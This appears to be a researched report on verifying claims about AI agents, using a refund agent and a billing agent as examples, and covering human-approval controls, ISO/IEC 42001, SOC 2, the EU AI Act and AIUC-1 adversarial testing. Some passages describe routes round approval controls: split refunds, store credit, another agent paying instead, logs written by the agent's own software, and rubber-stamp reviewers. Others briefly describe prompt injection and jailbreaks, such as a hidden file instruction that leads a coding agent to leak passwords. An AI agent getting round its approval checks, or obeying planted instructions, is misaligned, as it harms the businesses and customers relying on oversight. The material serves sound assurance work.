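Suppose an online shop is considering a vendor's refund agent, and the vendor's website promises that "a human approves all large refunds". The promise doesn't define "large", specify the period it covers or require approval before payment. The timing matters because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, an agent that asks for approval only after an irreversible action is merely notifying someone.

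Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through a similar promise about an agent that sends emails outside a firm. Zhao argues that an assessor can check such a claim only if it specifies four things before anyone reads the records. For the refund agent they might be:

- Policy and version: under version 3 of the vendor's refund policy, an employee must approve any refund that takes the total for an order above $100. The approval comes before the payment and names the order and the amount.
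- Actions and period: all refunds that the agent paid for this shop from 1 March to 31 August 2026.
- Records and their writers: the agent's log, written by the agent's own software; the approval log, written by a separate server that the vendor's security team runs; and the payment company's statement.
- Decision rule: the claim fails if the statement shows a refund by the agent that needed approval and the complete approval log has none. It holds if the records cover every refund and each one complied. Otherwise the assessor reports it as undecided and names the missing record.

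The assessor first attempts refunds of $100 and $100.01 on a copy of the system, which shows whether the limit works that day. The assessor then checks the payment company's statement and the agent's log against each other. If a payment on the statement is missing from the log, the log is incomplete, and if a logged refund is missing from the statement, it may never have happened. Finally, for each refund that needed approval, the assessor looks for an earlier approval of the same order and amount.

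Suppose 310 refunds needed approval and 308 of them match an entry on the approval server. For one of the other two, a refund of $180, the agent's chat window recorded that an employee clicked "confirm", but the server has no entry. Zhao counts an equivalent email as a violation, because the policy requires an approval from the server and the agent's own software wrote the confirmation. The $180 refund is therefore enough to disprove the claim. The other refund stays undecided because the server's log for that hour is lost, so nobody can check whether it held an approval.

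A financial auditor might still call this control effective, because the PCAOB standard allows an effective control to have some deviations. The customer therefore needs to know which rule the assessor applied. A vendor that expects occasional slips should claim that humans approve, say, 99% of large refunds.

The customer also needs to know whether a control failed or there was too little evidence to tell. *AI Governance Control Stack* grades controls as supported, partially supported or unsupported, and both of the unmatched refunds could fall under "unsupported". The prototype auditor in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) lists unknowns separately from confirmed findings, along with the evidence that would resolve them. Its conclusions matched the expected ones in six prepared scenarios, which tested only feasibility.

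Even if all 310 refunds had matched, the claim would still depend on the payment company's statement. Zhao proves why in a simple model where every record comes from the vendor, which could have left out a refund that broke the rule. The records would look the same whether the claim was true or false, so no method that reads only those records can confirm it. Digital signatures don't solve this, because they protect the entries in a log and can't reveal an entry that nobody wrote. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a tamper-evident chain, applied to the log that an agent's software kept about itself, flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. Zhao's own email case is invented for teaching, and the method has not yet been tried on a real deployment.

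### Three ways round the refund claim

The policy adds up the refunds on each order, so splitting one refund into several doesn't avoid it. But it would miss three $80 refunds on three orders from the same customer. It would also miss store credit, which never appears on the payment company's statement. The assessor can search for clusters of refunds to one customer, or for an unusually high number of refunds just below $100. Even if they find such a pattern, the claim as written would still be true, so the assessor should report the pattern separately and the vendor should tighten the policy.

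If an employee approved 200 of the 310 refunds within two seconds of seeing them, every record would match, but the control might still be useless. Hsu and colleagues would check how long approvals take, how often reviewers change or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows them which account the action affects and what the consequences would be. If the log shows reflexive approval, they would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a maximum workload per reviewer. If a reviewer's workload exceeds that limit, the deployer must slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

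None of these measures has an obvious pass mark. Two seconds may be enough for an unopened jumper, and reviewers may reject nothing because the agent's proposals are good. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from the AI developer Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt their agents more often. Users can therefore supervise an agent actively even if they carefully review few of its actions before approving them.

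A better test is to slip wrong refunds into the queue, block them before any money moves, and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve 14 of 20 wrong refunds, the shop learns more than it would from 310 matching approvals. But reviewers may concentrate harder when they know they are being audited. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work.

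Auditors of company accounts have struggled with the same problem. In the PCAOB's *Observations From 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012), one of the most pervasive deficiencies was that audit firms had not sufficiently tested management reviews, such as monthly comparisons of budgets with actual results. A manager's signature on such a review doesn't show that the manager looked for errors. If trained auditors often accepted too little evidence of human review in a field with decades of practice, AI assessors will probably do so too.

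The third gap is that another agent may be able to pay the customer. Suppose the vendor also runs a complaints agent that can make goodwill payments of any size from the shop's account. A customer whose $300 refund is waiting for approval could get the money from that agent instead, and the refund claim would still hold. Assessments often leave some agents out. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, says that companies with several agents typically start an AIUC-1 assessment with those that pose the highest risk. Agents can also do things together that none can do alone. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. The shop can close this gap by making the claim cover every payment to a customer from the shop's account, whichever agent starts it.

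### Writing the scope statement

The scope statement tells the customer where the claim stops. Hsu and colleagues tie each claim to one deployed system, because the same product carries different risks in a test environment with read-only access and in live use with permission to make payments. Adapted to the refund agent, their list of contents comes to roughly this:

- System: the model and version, the software around it with its settings, and where it runs.
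- Tools and permissions: every tool and account the agent can use, which actions it may take and which it may not.
- Connected agents: which other agents it can call on, and what they may do on its behalf.
- Setting: the shop, the types of customer, the countries and the data involved.
- Owner: a named person who answers for the deployment.
- Exclusions: the uses, actions and systems that the assessor did not examine.
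- Validity: the date on which the claim expires, and the changes that end it sooner.

The exclusions in a claim deserve as much care as the rest of it. Hsu and colleagues give a sample claim for an agent that sorts alerts about possible financial crime. The claim covers rapid movement of funds and structuring (breaking up payments to avoid notice). It excludes trade-based laundering, terrorist financing, sanctions evasion and complex shell companies. A bank that read only "reliable for alert triage" could easily assume the agent handled those too.

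The statement should also describe the records. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) asks for three facts about each important record: the population it came from, what the collector left out and why, and whether the collection finished. It cites a company that checked its own register of 3,413 web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, reading had stopped exactly at the software's size limit. Nobody had tampered with these records, and a digital signature on them would have been valid. Similarly, an export of the shop's refunds that stops at 10,000 rows could be authentic and still leave out all of August.

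### Two proposals for structured assurance

Two recent proposals would replace one-off claims like these with a standard procedure or format. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for outside assessors. The assessor interviews people in up to six roles, from company leaders to those the system affects, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then uses a table of criteria to rate each aspect of the work on four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate ratings for how the team worked and what resulted. The system as a whole gets one of four grades, one of which means that the assessor had too little access to judge. A company therefore can't use a vague report to hide that it refused access.

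The researchers tried the procedure on two systems, neither of which they describe as an agent. They interviewed four people about a tool that labelled business documents at a large private firm, and seven about a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. The interviews uncovered problems with both tools. Leaders had pushed for the document tool to show that they were doing something with AI, and the team ended up "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool had no way to find out how it affected the people concerned.

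Six experts in AI assurance or governance then heard a ten-minute presentation and gave their views. Most found the procedure sound and expected professionals to learn it easily, though some warned that assessors might reach inconsistent judgements. One could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to it, because internal teams know the business better.

These trials tested only part of the procedure, which is meant to judge results as well as process. The researchers collected no data on model performance and no project documents in either trial. They relied on interviews, which financial auditors rank as the lowest form of evidence. They also applied the procedure themselves, and had used the first system's interviews to help write the criteria. PwC, which sells assurance services, provided part of the funding. Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory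 and call for studies that follow systems over time.

The Agent Reliability Profile, which Hsu and colleagues published in September 2026 as a working draft from the non-profit MLCommons, is a standard format for claims about agents in finance. Each claim states that an agent works reliably within a boundary with four parts:

- Autonomy, on a scale from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval inside limits that software enforces.
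- The setting in which it works, such as retail fraud alerts.
- The actions it may and may not take, drawn from 12 classes that run from reading data to creating other agents.
- The controls around it, from a catalogue of 55.

The refund agent would probably count as T3, because it pays small refunds by itself and refers those above a set threshold to a person. A vendor that advertises human approval might prefer T2, but T2 requires a person to approve every material action.

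Each part of the boundary also gets an evidence level. At level 1 the vendor compiles the claim from its own documents and settings, at level 2 it tests the running agent, and at level 3 a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. The overall level is the lowest of the four parts' levels. If an outside assessor has tested the refund agent's actions and controls (level 3), the vendor has tested the setting (level 2), and nobody has tested the approvals (level 1), the overall level is 1. This rule stops a vendor from claiming a higher overall level by testing its software thoroughly while leaving the approvals untested.

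Hsu and colleagues report no trials. They first want to find out whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words, and later whether testing live agents reveals controls that exist in the documents but not in the settings. They also haven't decided who would qualify as an independent assessor, so no company can obtain a level 3 profile yet.

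## Certifying the organisation: ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

When the energy retailer asks its vendor for proof, the vendor will probably send a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, or an accountant's SOC 2 report, rather than a claim written specially for the billing agent. Both involve an examination by an outsider, but mainly of the company, so the retailer has to work out how much it can learn from them about the agent.

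### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI can seek a certificate. The standard has the same structure as ISO's standards for quality, information security and environmental management, so a company that already holds one of those certificates can extend its existing management system. DQS, a German certification body that sells these audits, describes the requirements clause by clause.

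The vendor first sets the scope, meaning the products, teams and sites that its management system will cover. A vendor with a billing agent and a sales agent may include only one of them. The vendor must also consider which laws apply, who has a stake in its AI, and how people might foreseeably misuse it.

It then carries out two assessments. For the risk assessment, the vendor identifies what could go wrong, judges how likely and how serious each problem is, and compares the result with the level of risk it has decided to accept. The impact assessment covers the consequences for individuals, groups and society. Their results can differ greatly. If the agent reveals a customer's new address to a violent former partner, the vendor may lose little money, but the harm to the customer could be grave.

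Next, the vendor chooses controls to deal with what it found. Annex A of the standard lists 38 of them in nine areas:

- policies for AI
- internal organisation, such as who is responsible for what
- resources, including data, tools and people
- assessing impacts
- the life cycle of AI systems, from design to operation
- data
- information for customers and others affected
- use of AI systems
- relationships with suppliers and customers

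The vendor can leave out controls it doesn't need and add its own. It lists the controls it has included and excluded, with its reasons, in a statement of applicability. For example, a vendor that builds on another company's model might exclude a control on acquiring training data because it trains no models. This statement is usually more useful to a customer than the certificate because it shows which controls the vendor committed to.

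The vendor also has to run the system, audit it internally and have top management review the results. The certification body then audits the vendor in two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents and decide whether the vendor is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and inspect records to check whether the vendor does what its documents describe. The vendor has to correct any major failure to meet the standard before it can get a certificate, but for a minor failure it only needs an acceptable plan to correct it.

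The certificate lasts three years. The auditors return each year for a surveillance audit, which normally covers only part of the system, and the vendor needs a recertification audit at the end of the cycle.

Figures on take-up and prices are hard to find. DQS wrote in June 2026 that the number of certified organisations was still growing and accreditation arrangements were still developing, but gave no count. Certifiers are still entering the market. The US accounting firm Aprio gained its accreditation in July 2026, according to O'Bannon's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026).

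DQS doesn't publish a price either and quotes for each client. The fee depends largely on the auditors' time. In older ISO schemes, a surveillance audit usually takes about a third as long as the initial one. If the same holds here, a vendor whose initial audit takes nine days would pay for 15 days of auditing before it has to recertify. It would also have to pay for its own staff's time, and a company that has to build its controls from scratch could easily spend more on that than on the auditors.

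### Rules for the certification bodies

An auditor experienced in auditing factories or data centres may know little about AI. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds AI-specific rules to the general ones for certification bodies. Accreditation bodies can use it to check whether a certifier is fit to certify AI management systems.

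Independence rules bar a certification body from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They also bar it from carrying out clients' internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". Its staff can teach public courses and point out where a client could improve, but they can't recommend a specific solution. The body can't outsource certification work to another firm.

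Each auditor needs a university-level education or its equivalent, at least four years of practical experience in IT or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. They also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent practice in auditing management systems. The team as a whole must know every control in Annex A, understand machine learning, and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

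These requirements for technical knowledge are modest. An auditor with one year of AI experience can probably tell whether the vendor reviews its monitor's alerts, but may struggle to judge whether the vendor's tests for hijacked agents are any good. Team leaders normally need experience from three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027 three information-security audits can count instead. A customer could reasonably ask who led the audit and what that person had audited before.

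ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certification body to ask, before the audit, whether the client will withhold anything, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the auditors can't do their job without that material, the audit can't go ahead until the client gives them access. A certified organisation may therefore have withheld material that the certification body thought the auditors didn't need.

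The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. It must also state that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services. A vendor that puts an "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" badge on its billing agent is therefore misusing the certificate.

### Why very different agents can have the same certificate

AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that individual people cannot be certified because the certification body assesses the management system. For the same reason, the certificate is not a verdict on an AI agent.

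Suppose one vendor of billing agents accepts very little risk and requires human approval for refunds above €200, while another treats fraud as a normal business expense and sets the limit at €20,000. Both can be certified if they assessed their risks, justified their decisions, made someone responsible for them and reviewed the results. Annex A includes controls on logging and on monitoring AI systems in use, but it doesn't set a refund limit.

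The auditors may well look at the agent's records. They might pick ten alerts from the monitor and check that somebody dealt with each one, to see whether the vendor follows its own procedure. They don't have to attack the agent, measure how often it pays the wrong person or repeat the vendor's tests. If the vendor's procedure requires a test before each release, a report showing that the agent passed may satisfy them, even if the test was easy.

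The certificate still gives the retailer reason to believe that the vendor has thought about what its AI could do to people, has made someone responsible for it, and has a procedure for learning from incidents. Such a vendor should be quicker to notice and respond when something goes wrong. But the studies of ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart, give reason not to assume that a company with a working management system also gets better results than its competitors.

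A company that wants a mark on the product itself needs a product certification scheme, which comes under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065. The assessor can use an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating checks and concentrate on the product.

### What a SOC 2 report contains

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and only a licensed accounting firm can sign a report. Other accountants peer-review these firms' work, though some reports have been fakes. A SOC 2 report is much longer than a certificate, and vendors usually show it only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

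In the description, the vendor's management explains what the service does, which software, people and data it involves, what the vendor has promised customers, and which controls it uses to keep those promises. Management also signs an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable. The accountant then gives an opinion on whether management is right.

The accountant judges the controls against the AICPA's trust services criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor decides whether to add the others. The accountant assesses whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the vendor kept its commitments to customers, so a vendor that makes few commitments has less to prove. If the retailer wants a human to approve refunds above €200, it should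 check that the description lists this as a commitment.

There are two types of SOC 2 report. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on the description and on the design of the controls as of a single date. A Type 1 report dated 30 June could confirm that the vendor had a suitable approval control in place that day. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, often between three and twelve months, and lists each test and its result. These tests provide evidence of "operating effectiveness". If the vendor had switched off approvals in March to clear a backlog, a Type 1 report in June would not reveal it. A Type 2 report covering January to June might, unless the accountant tested only a sample of refunds and the sample missed the problem.

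When a test finds a failure, the accountant records an exception, such as 2 of 25 former employees keeping their access for a week after leaving. The accountant then decides whether the failures are serious enough to affect the opinion. An unqualified opinion is the good result, and the accountant can give one despite several exceptions. A qualified opinion means that the accountant is satisfied except on specific points. An adverse opinion means that the problems are serious and widespread, and an accountant who couldn't get enough evidence gives no opinion at all. A vendor can truthfully claim to "have a SOC 2 report" in all these cases, so the retailer has to read both the opinion and the list of exceptions.

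Suppliers are a bigger problem for AI agents than for most software. The billing vendor probably rents its servers from a cloud company and its model from an AI developer. Under the "carve-out" method, the report names the services those suppliers provide and the controls the vendor expects them to have, but the accountant doesn't test those controls. Under the "inclusive" method, the accountant tests them too, but the supplier has to cooperate and sign its own assertion. A small vendor has little chance of persuading a large AI developer to do that. If the vendor's report carves out the model developer, the retailer can't learn from it how the developer stores customers' messages or tests a new version of the model before switching the agent to it, and would have to ask for the developer's own report.

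The vendor can also leave some controls to the customer. The report lists these as complementary user entity controls, and the accountant's opinion assumes that customers carry them out. The retailer might have to remove former staff from the approval screen, choose the refund limit and review the approval log every week. If the retailer never set a limit, the agent could pay a €5,000 refund without approval even if every control the accountant tested worked.

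Some reports end with a section of other information from management, such as replies to the exceptions or plans for the coming year. The accountant gives no opinion on this section, so a description there of the vendor's "responsible AI programme" has no more authority than one on its website.

### SOC 2 has no criteria for AI

The AICPA issued the current criteria in 2017 and revised the accompanying guidance in 2022. As of August 2026, it did not appear to have proposed any AI-specific criteria, although it has a joint offering with AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard for agents.

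The existing SOC 2 criteria still apply to an AI agent if the system description includes it. Under the security criteria, the accountant examines who can change the agent's settings, how the vendor protects its access tokens, and whether anyone approves new versions. The thieves in the Drift case got in with stolen tokens, and a SOC 2 report is more relevant to that kind of risk than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

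Processing integrity is the category closest to the agent's behaviour, because it covers whether the system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. A vendor could have an accountant test the refund limit under this category. But the category is optional, and its criteria were written for software that always handles the same input in the same way. They include no test of whether a customer can talk the agent into a refund, or of how often it invents a billing rule. An accountant could examine controls against both problems if the vendor included them in its description, but a vendor with weak controls has no reason to include them.

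### What counts under the EU AI Act

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no special status under the EU's AI Act, though vendors often mention the two together. That status belongs to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to any authority that thinks the company is breaking the law.

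So far only EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems, has this status. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it as part of a larger set. The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The presumption extends only to the legal requirements that a standard covers, and an annex matches the standard's clauses to those requirements. EN 18286 covers one of the ten areas in which the Commission asked for standards, so a company that follows it gains no presumption on the others, which include human oversight, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity.

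ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity because the Commission has not cited it. European bodies can adopt international standards, and the Commission says it prefers to build on them. But it asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management system that the Act requires. For example, "risk" in ISO's management standards means the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's own objectives, whereas in the Act it means the likelihood and severity of harm. A company could manage risks to its objectives well and still neglect risks of harm. DQS, which has a commercial interest in the certificate, also says that certification is not equivalent to compliance with the Act. The work a company does for ISO/IEC 42001 can still help it prepare to comply.

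The dates have changed, and many older guides are now wrong. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, names late standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new timetable:

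- 2 August 2026: most of the Act's general rules began to apply.
- 2 December 2027: the rules begin to apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and credit.
- 2 August 2028: the rules begin to apply to high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

The Act also uses words differently from most writing on agents. A "provider" is the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, and a "deployer" is the business that uses it. The billing vendor would be a provider and the energy retailer a deployer. An agent that answers billing questions and pays refunds probably isn't high-risk, so the retailer doesn't much need EN 18286 for this purchase. The standard would matter if the vendor also sold an agent that screens job applicants.

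Even then, there may be no outside assessor. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) points out that providers of most Annex III systems assess themselves, and can even declare that a system isn't high-risk. It also describes the draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, which would require providers to choose a measure of fairness, justify it, and set the errors they will tolerate before they start testing. That would prevent them from choosing a pass mark to fit the results. But the results would go into technical documents that only the provider and the authorities see. A customer told that a system "complies with the AI Act" will often be relying on the provider's own declaration, backed by the threat of penalties.

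### The Appia Foundation

A vendor with customers in several countries may face a dozen standards and as many questionnaires, most of them too general for an assessor to test against. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched the Appia Foundation to turn such standards into common criteria that assessors can apply. Appia's specifications will have one layer of requirements and guidance, and another with what assessors need to check them. The 13 founding members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard, Siemens, the testing company Nemko and the AI insurance firm Armilla.

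The most useful idea is to pass evidence along the supply chain. The model developer would show once that its model meets the relevant specifications. The billing vendor would reuse that evidence and have an assessor examine only what the vendor added, such as the tools, permissions and approval screen. This could fill some of the gap that carve-outs leave in SOC 2 reports and would spare small vendors much repeated work.

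It will work only if the evidence still holds after the vendor has built on the model. A model that refuses to reveal personal data in the developer's tests may behave differently once it has a customer database and instructions to be as helpful as possible. The specifications will need to state which findings a vendor can reuse and which it must retest. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists details that assessments of the most advanced AI should disclose, including the system tested, the tools it could use and the checks on the results. With those details, an assessor could at least see how far the tested system differs from the vendor's agent.

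Appia's members are still writing its criteria in working groups, according to Nemko Digital, so no vendor can offer its customers an Appia assessment yet. The members include companies whose own products would be assessed under the criteria, which falls short of the independence from the AI industry that Papakonstantinou and colleagues want for certifiers. Insurers and industrial buyers have reasons to push for strict criteria, but it is too early to tell whether they will succeed. Since the Commission did not request Appia's specifications, following them would give no presumption of conformity in the EU.

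### What each document allows a vendor to claim

None of these documents justifies calling the billing vendor's agent safe, or even certified. The last column of the table gives the strongest claim a vendor could honestly make on its website.

| Document | What it covers | Who signs it | How long it lasts | What the holder may truthfully say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The system for managing AI, within a stated scope | A certification body, preferably an accredited one | Three years, subject to yearly surveillance | "Our AI management system for billing products is certified to ISO/IEC 42001." |
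| SOC 2 Type 1 report | The description and design of controls on one date | An accounting firm; management signs the assertion | No expiry date, but it describes a single day | "An accountant found our controls suitably designed on 30 June." |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The same, plus how the controls worked over a period | An accounting firm; management signs the assertion | No expiry date; customers usually expect a new one each year | "An accountant found that our controls worked from January to June. The report lists the exceptions." |
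| Statement that the company follows EN 18286 | The provider's quality management system | The provider, unless it chooses to hire an assessor | As long as the provider follows the standard and the EU still cites it | "We follow EN 18286, so EU law presumes that we meet the requirements it covers." |
| EU declaration of conformity, for high-risk AI | Whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements | The provider; a few kinds of system also need an outside body's approval | No fixed term; the provider has to keep it up to date | "We declare that this system meets the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI." |

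## Certifying the agent: testing under AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, and its certificate covers a particular agent rather than the company that runs it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025. AIUC-1 requires a kind of testing that ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 do not. To earn the certificate, the energy retailer's vendor would have to let AIUC attack its billing agent with trick requests and record how the agent responds.

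AIUC wrote the standard with help from the law firm Orrick, the research organisation MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance, according to Schellman (2026), the first audit firm to work with the scheme. The standard builds on existing guidance, including MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems and a widely used list of security weaknesses in applications built on language models. A consortium of security executives from large companies also has input into the standard, and it grew from more than 60 members in February 2026 to more than 250 by August. Many members work for companies that buy agents, so they have a reason to want demanding tests.

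### Six principles and a moving list of requirements

The standard has six principles. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the maker of a certified customer-service agent, describes what each one covers:

- Data and privacy: how the vendor uses and keeps customers' data, and whether the agent can leak it to other customers.
- Security: protection against attackers, who may use prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the agent reads) or jailbreaks (wording that talks the model out of its rules).
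- Safety: testing before release, safeguards against harmful or off-topic answers, and human review of flagged cases.
- Reliability: invented answers, known as hallucinations, and unsafe use of tools, such as looking up records the agent has no business seeing.
- Accountability: named owners, approval procedures, plans for incidents, checks on suppliers, and logs.
- Society: safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

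The retailer will care most about privacy, security and reliability. But a billing agent might also give help with weapons, because it runs on a general-purpose model that can answer questions about much more than billing.

Under these principles the standard has more than 50 controls, some mandatory and some optional. The software vendor Aguardic counted seven requirements for data and privacy (all mandatory), nine for security (some optional) and twelve for safety. Two certified agents may therefore have met different sets of requirements, and a customer has to ask which optional ones the agent's vendor chose to meet.

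The evidence for each requirement also varies in strength. Zeltser, a security executive who has written about compliance schemes for years, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society, which depend more on judgement. Zeltser advises customers to check what testing the vendor did under those two principles.

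AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so it can respond to a new kind of attack within months. But agents certified in January and October may have faced different requirements under the same name, so the customer also needs to know which version each agent was tested against.

The 2026 revisions added requirements for coding agents, which read files that strangers may have written, run commands and change programs that other people rely on. A hidden instruction in a downloaded file could lead an agent to leak its owner's passwords, and test conversations about refunds would not uncover that weakness.

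### From scope to certificate

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) and Fin's guide describe the certification in slightly different orders, but they agree on the main steps. For the billing vendor it would go roughly like this:

1. Scope: the vendor chooses which agent to certify and sets up an environment for the tests.
2. Evidence: the vendor gathers its policies, technical documents, descriptions of safeguards and records of its own tests. AIUC's staff look for gaps.
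3. First repairs: AIUC works with the vendor to fill the gaps, for example by writing a missing incident plan or adding a filter.
4. Technical tests: AIUC runs its scenarios against the agent, looking for invented answers, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool use and harmful output.
5. Further repairs: the vendor deals with the weaknesses that the tests exposed.
6. Audit and report: an accredited auditor assesses the evidence against the standard, and the vendor receives a report that includes the test results.
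7. Certificate: AIUC issues it for 12 months, along with a badge for the vendor's website.
8. Retesting: AIUC tests the agent again at least every three months. Without these tests the certificate lapses.

Schellman estimates that most organisations need four to eight weeks. Fin cites an AIUC estimate of five to ten weeks and says the time depends on how mature the vendor's safeguards are.

The first step matters most to the retailer. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", as Zeltser points out, so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools, data and settings to include. If the vendor certified a version that only answers questions, the certificate wouldn't cover refunds. A customer probably can't match a scope that mentions only "the agent" to the product on sale.

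The auditor named on the report may not be the one that attacked the agent in testing. Under Schellman's arrangement, AIUC carries out the technical evaluations and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects audit evidence and writes detailed reports. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the British certification firm's role as auditing operational controls, meaning governance, policies and processes. Customers can take doubts about the refund approvals to the auditor, but they need AIUC's results to learn how the agent responded to a hidden instruction.

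AIUC also helps vendors prepare for its own assessment, a conflict of interest that ISO/IEC 42006 forbids to certifiers of AI management systems.

"Accredited" means something different under AIUC-1 than under ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC itself, not an outside body such as ANAB, accredits the auditors. Schellman holds ANAB accreditation, but for ISO/IEC 42001. More auditors have joined in 2026, with Coalfire (2026) announcing provisional accreditation in May and Sensiba (2026) full accreditation in November.

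### Which agents have a certificate

UiPath, which makes software for automating office work, got its certificate in March 2026. ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1* reports that the assessment covered "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios".

KPMG (2026) announced in August that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms to have a certified agent. The certificate covers only aIQ Capture, a platform KPMG built to gather knowledge about organisations. The platform went through more than 900 technical tests, covering areas such as hallucinations, prompt injection, harmful content and conversations in high-risk fields. The announcement doesn't give the number of failures.

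In November, the accounting software company BlackLine said it had the first certified platform for financial operations run by agents (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

AIUC did not necessarily examine UiPath twice as thoroughly as KPMG. One company counted scenarios and the other counted tests, and a single scenario might contain several tests. The agents also do different work, and one that can move money needs more tests than one that only summarises interviews. Difficulty matters too, because a thousand easy tests may reveal less than fifty hard ones.

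Other holders include Fin, the legal assistant Harvey, and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable. Many of the announcements claim a "first" in some line of business, so the certificate must still be rare in most of them. For now, the retailer shouldn't count the lack of a certificate against a vendor.

### The AICPA offering and the STAR registry

In October 2026 the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, announced a joint assurance certification with AIUC. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combining SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents. According to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026), the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

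There is a good case for combining a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 testing. The SOC 2 examination can catch weak protection of access tokens, the kind of risk behind the Drift theft, while AIUC tests whether a customer can talk the agent into a refund.

Some vendors had already combined AIUC-1 with other credentials themselves. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, announced in May that it had added AIUC-1 to the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and SOC 2 Type 2 report it already held.

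A customer who receives a combined package should check that its parts match. A SOC 2 report might cover the vendor's whole platform from January to June, while AIUC tested one agent in September, after its model had changed. "Comprehensive" also overstates the coverage of any review whose scope the vendor helps set. The SOC 2 criteria may change soon, since the AICPA has proposed updates and is taking comments until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

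Customers can also look for AIUC-1 in the STAR registry, a public list of the security and privacy controls of cloud and AI services. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), which runs the registry, announced in June that companies already listed there could add an AIUC-1 "trustmark" to their entry once certified. Customers can then check a vendor's claim somewhere other than the vendor's own website, which should make a false claim riskier. The trustmark involves no additional test of the agent. A certified company that has never joined STAR won't appear, so a missing trustmark doesn't prove that a vendor is uncertified.

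### What a clean result proves

Suppose the retailer's billing agent passes 900 tests without a failure. It might hold 10,000 conversations a day, and 900 tests can't rule out a failure rate that would matter at that scale.

If the agent fails with probability p in each test, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all 900 is (1 − p)^900. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

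(1 − p)^900 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/900) ≈ 0.0033, or 0.33%

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives almost the same answer. At that rate, the agent would fail in about 33 of its 10,000 daily conversations. A failure might be a wrong meter reading or a customer's address given to a stranger.

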